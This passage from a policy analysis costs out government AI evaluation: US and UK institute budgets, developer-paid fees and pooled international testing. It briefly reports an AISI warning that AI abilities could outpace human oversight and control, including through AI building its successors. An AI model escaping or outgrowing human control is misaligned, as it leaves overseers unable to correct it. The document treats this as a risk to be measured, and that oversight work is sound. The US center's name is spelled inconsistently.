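Steady funding has also let the AI Security Institute (AISI) measure trends, which requires repeating the same tests over several years. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of testing, both before and after models were released, in areas such as hacking, biology, safeguards and influence on people. According to AISI, the leading open models it tested in 2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A government can use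 this gap to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download a model with abilities that only a few companies control today.

AISI's work also reaches ministers directly. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of a parliamentary hearing on November 30, in which Prime Minister Burnham quoted a letter AISI had sent him the day before. In it, AISI warned that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham promised to publish the letter that afternoon.

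### What money doesn't fix

CAISI has problems that a larger budget wouldn't solve. According to the Associated Press, the center hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and in November the head of NIST was still running the center as acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and by August, soon after the Kimi K3 test, Congress was asking why.

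The administration's request looks odd because it includes $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models at a center that no longer publishes them. Unpublished evaluations can still help the government and the developers, but other researchers can't check them and the public can't learn from them.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money, and both could happen at once. AISI isn't independent of politicians either, since it is a directorate of a government department, but unlike the center, it kept publishing in late 2026.

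A larger budget doesn't give an agency access to a model or more time to test it either. An agency with five days before a release would be in much the same position with $100 million as with $10 million. A larger permanent staff helps somewhat, because they can have the tests ready when the model arrives.

### The case for larger appropriations

In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and the center (ARI, 2026). The signers include the business-software company Workday and an industry association, as well as safety groups and universities. They argue that NIST has a century of experience with measurement and a reputation for impartiality, and that reliable tests would increase public trust in AI. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

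The strongest argument for public money is that examiners don't have to ask developers for funding. Car safety offers a precedent in which carmakers don't choose the tester. The Associated Press story describes how the US government crashes cars itself, publishes the data and sets standards based on the results.

The campaign's weakness is that its supporters haven't agreed on what the money is for. ARI didn't name a sum in its letter, and Obernolte proposed $100 million but said he didn't know the right amount. By the estimate above, $20 million would pay for the low budget twice over, and $100 million would pay for the high one with $38 million left. Obernolte considers $20 million too little for the responsibilities his bill gives the center. He may well be right, but Congress can't judge whether $100 million is too much until it decides how many models the center should test and how thoroughly.

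The cap on the number of technical experts could matter as much as the total budget. In the high budget, increasing the staff from 30 to 100 researchers accounts for $23 million of the $53 million difference. A center that received the money but couldn't hire the researchers would have to spend it on contractors or on more computing than its staff had time to use.

### Making developers pay

The high budget is $6.2 million per model, about 3% of the $205 million that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at late-November prices. A large developer could easily afford that, and taxpayers might reasonably ask why the developer shouldn't pay it.

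Developers could hire private auditors, as companies do for their accounts. Private firms can pay better than governments and grow faster. But an auditor that depends on its client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The disclosure rules that Brundage and colleagues want would make this conflict of interest easier to see but would not remove it.

A fee paid to the government would avoid much of this problem, because the developer couldn't take its business elsewhere. The Patent and Trademark Office, part of the Commerce Department, already works this way. The House's 2027 spending bill would give it $5.16 billion, fully offset by the fees it collects, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary. A similar fee of $6.2 million for each frontier model tested would raise $62 million a year from ten models. It would require a law, though, and would have to be much lower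 for small developers and for organizations that earn nothing from the open models they release.

Fees paid by developers would make an agency's budget grow automatically with the number of models. But they wouldn't make the agency independent of politics, and developers might demand faster tests in return.

### Sharing the work between countries

Every institute that tests a model needs much the same tasks, software and security, so it makes sense to pay for them once. If ten countries split the high budget, each would pay $6.2 million, which is less than CAISSI receives. The Kimi K3 test suggests that two institutes can work together quickly when a release date is close.

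However, institutes that share costs don't necessarily share control. Adan and colleagues examined what each of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint exercises, from November 2024 to July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. In the exercise on languages, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, wrote the instructions for the people labeling the answers and led the analysis.

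Among the other members, Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the last one. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any exercise. Canada translated and labeled material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. It is a rich country with a funded institute, so lack of money can't fully explain why it has no documented runs. The records don't show whether Canada wanted this role or was given it.

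This division of labor can make the tests worse. In the last exercise, the grading software was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya could check the Kiswahili but had little power to fix errors because it didn't control the software. The study can't show that the division of labor caused the errors.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish. Direct access would add little to the cost. Rerunning 1,000 agent tasks on a model as expensive as Fable 5.2 would cost a country about $38,000. The right to publish may be harder to agree on, particularly while one of the largest members isn't publishing its own results.

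Relying on pooled testing is also risky for a country that gives up its own. The US took part in the first two joint exercises but not the third, and a change of government can end a partnership suddenly. A small country would be safer keeping a few people who can run tests and sharing the expensive work of writing new ones with other countries.

### Can a modest budget be enough?

The argument for a small budget is that token prices are falling fast and that an agency doesn't have to test everything. Falling prices help less than they seem to, because staff would still cost the same. By mid-November, a cheaper model had matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. If an agency's whole token bill fell in the same proportion, the low budget would drop from $9.1 million to $7.2 million and the high one from $61.8 million to $49.8 million, a saving of about a fifth in each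 case.

The newest models are also getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that costs at least triple each year. Tripling the token bill would raise the low budget to $13.4 million, more than CAISSI now has, and the high budget to nearly $90 million.

Narrower aims save much more because they require fewer people. An agency could concentrate on hacking and biological weapons, where the government has secret knowledge that private testers lack, and leave bias, medical advice and general ability to universities and companies. It could test four models a year in depth and check the rest quickly. The Kimi K3 test was useful even though it covered only hacking. $10 million is a reasonable budget for a center with aims like these, stable leadership and permission to publish.

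A narrow program could test for old problems and miss new ones. AISI's letter to the Prime Minister was about AI companies using AI to build their next models, which a test of a finished model's hacking skills would miss. Burnham responded by proposing that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Placing four people at each of five developers all year would cost $3.2 million to $5.6 million at the staff costs used above. AISI could pay for that from its new funding, but it would take a third to more than half of CAISSI's total budget.
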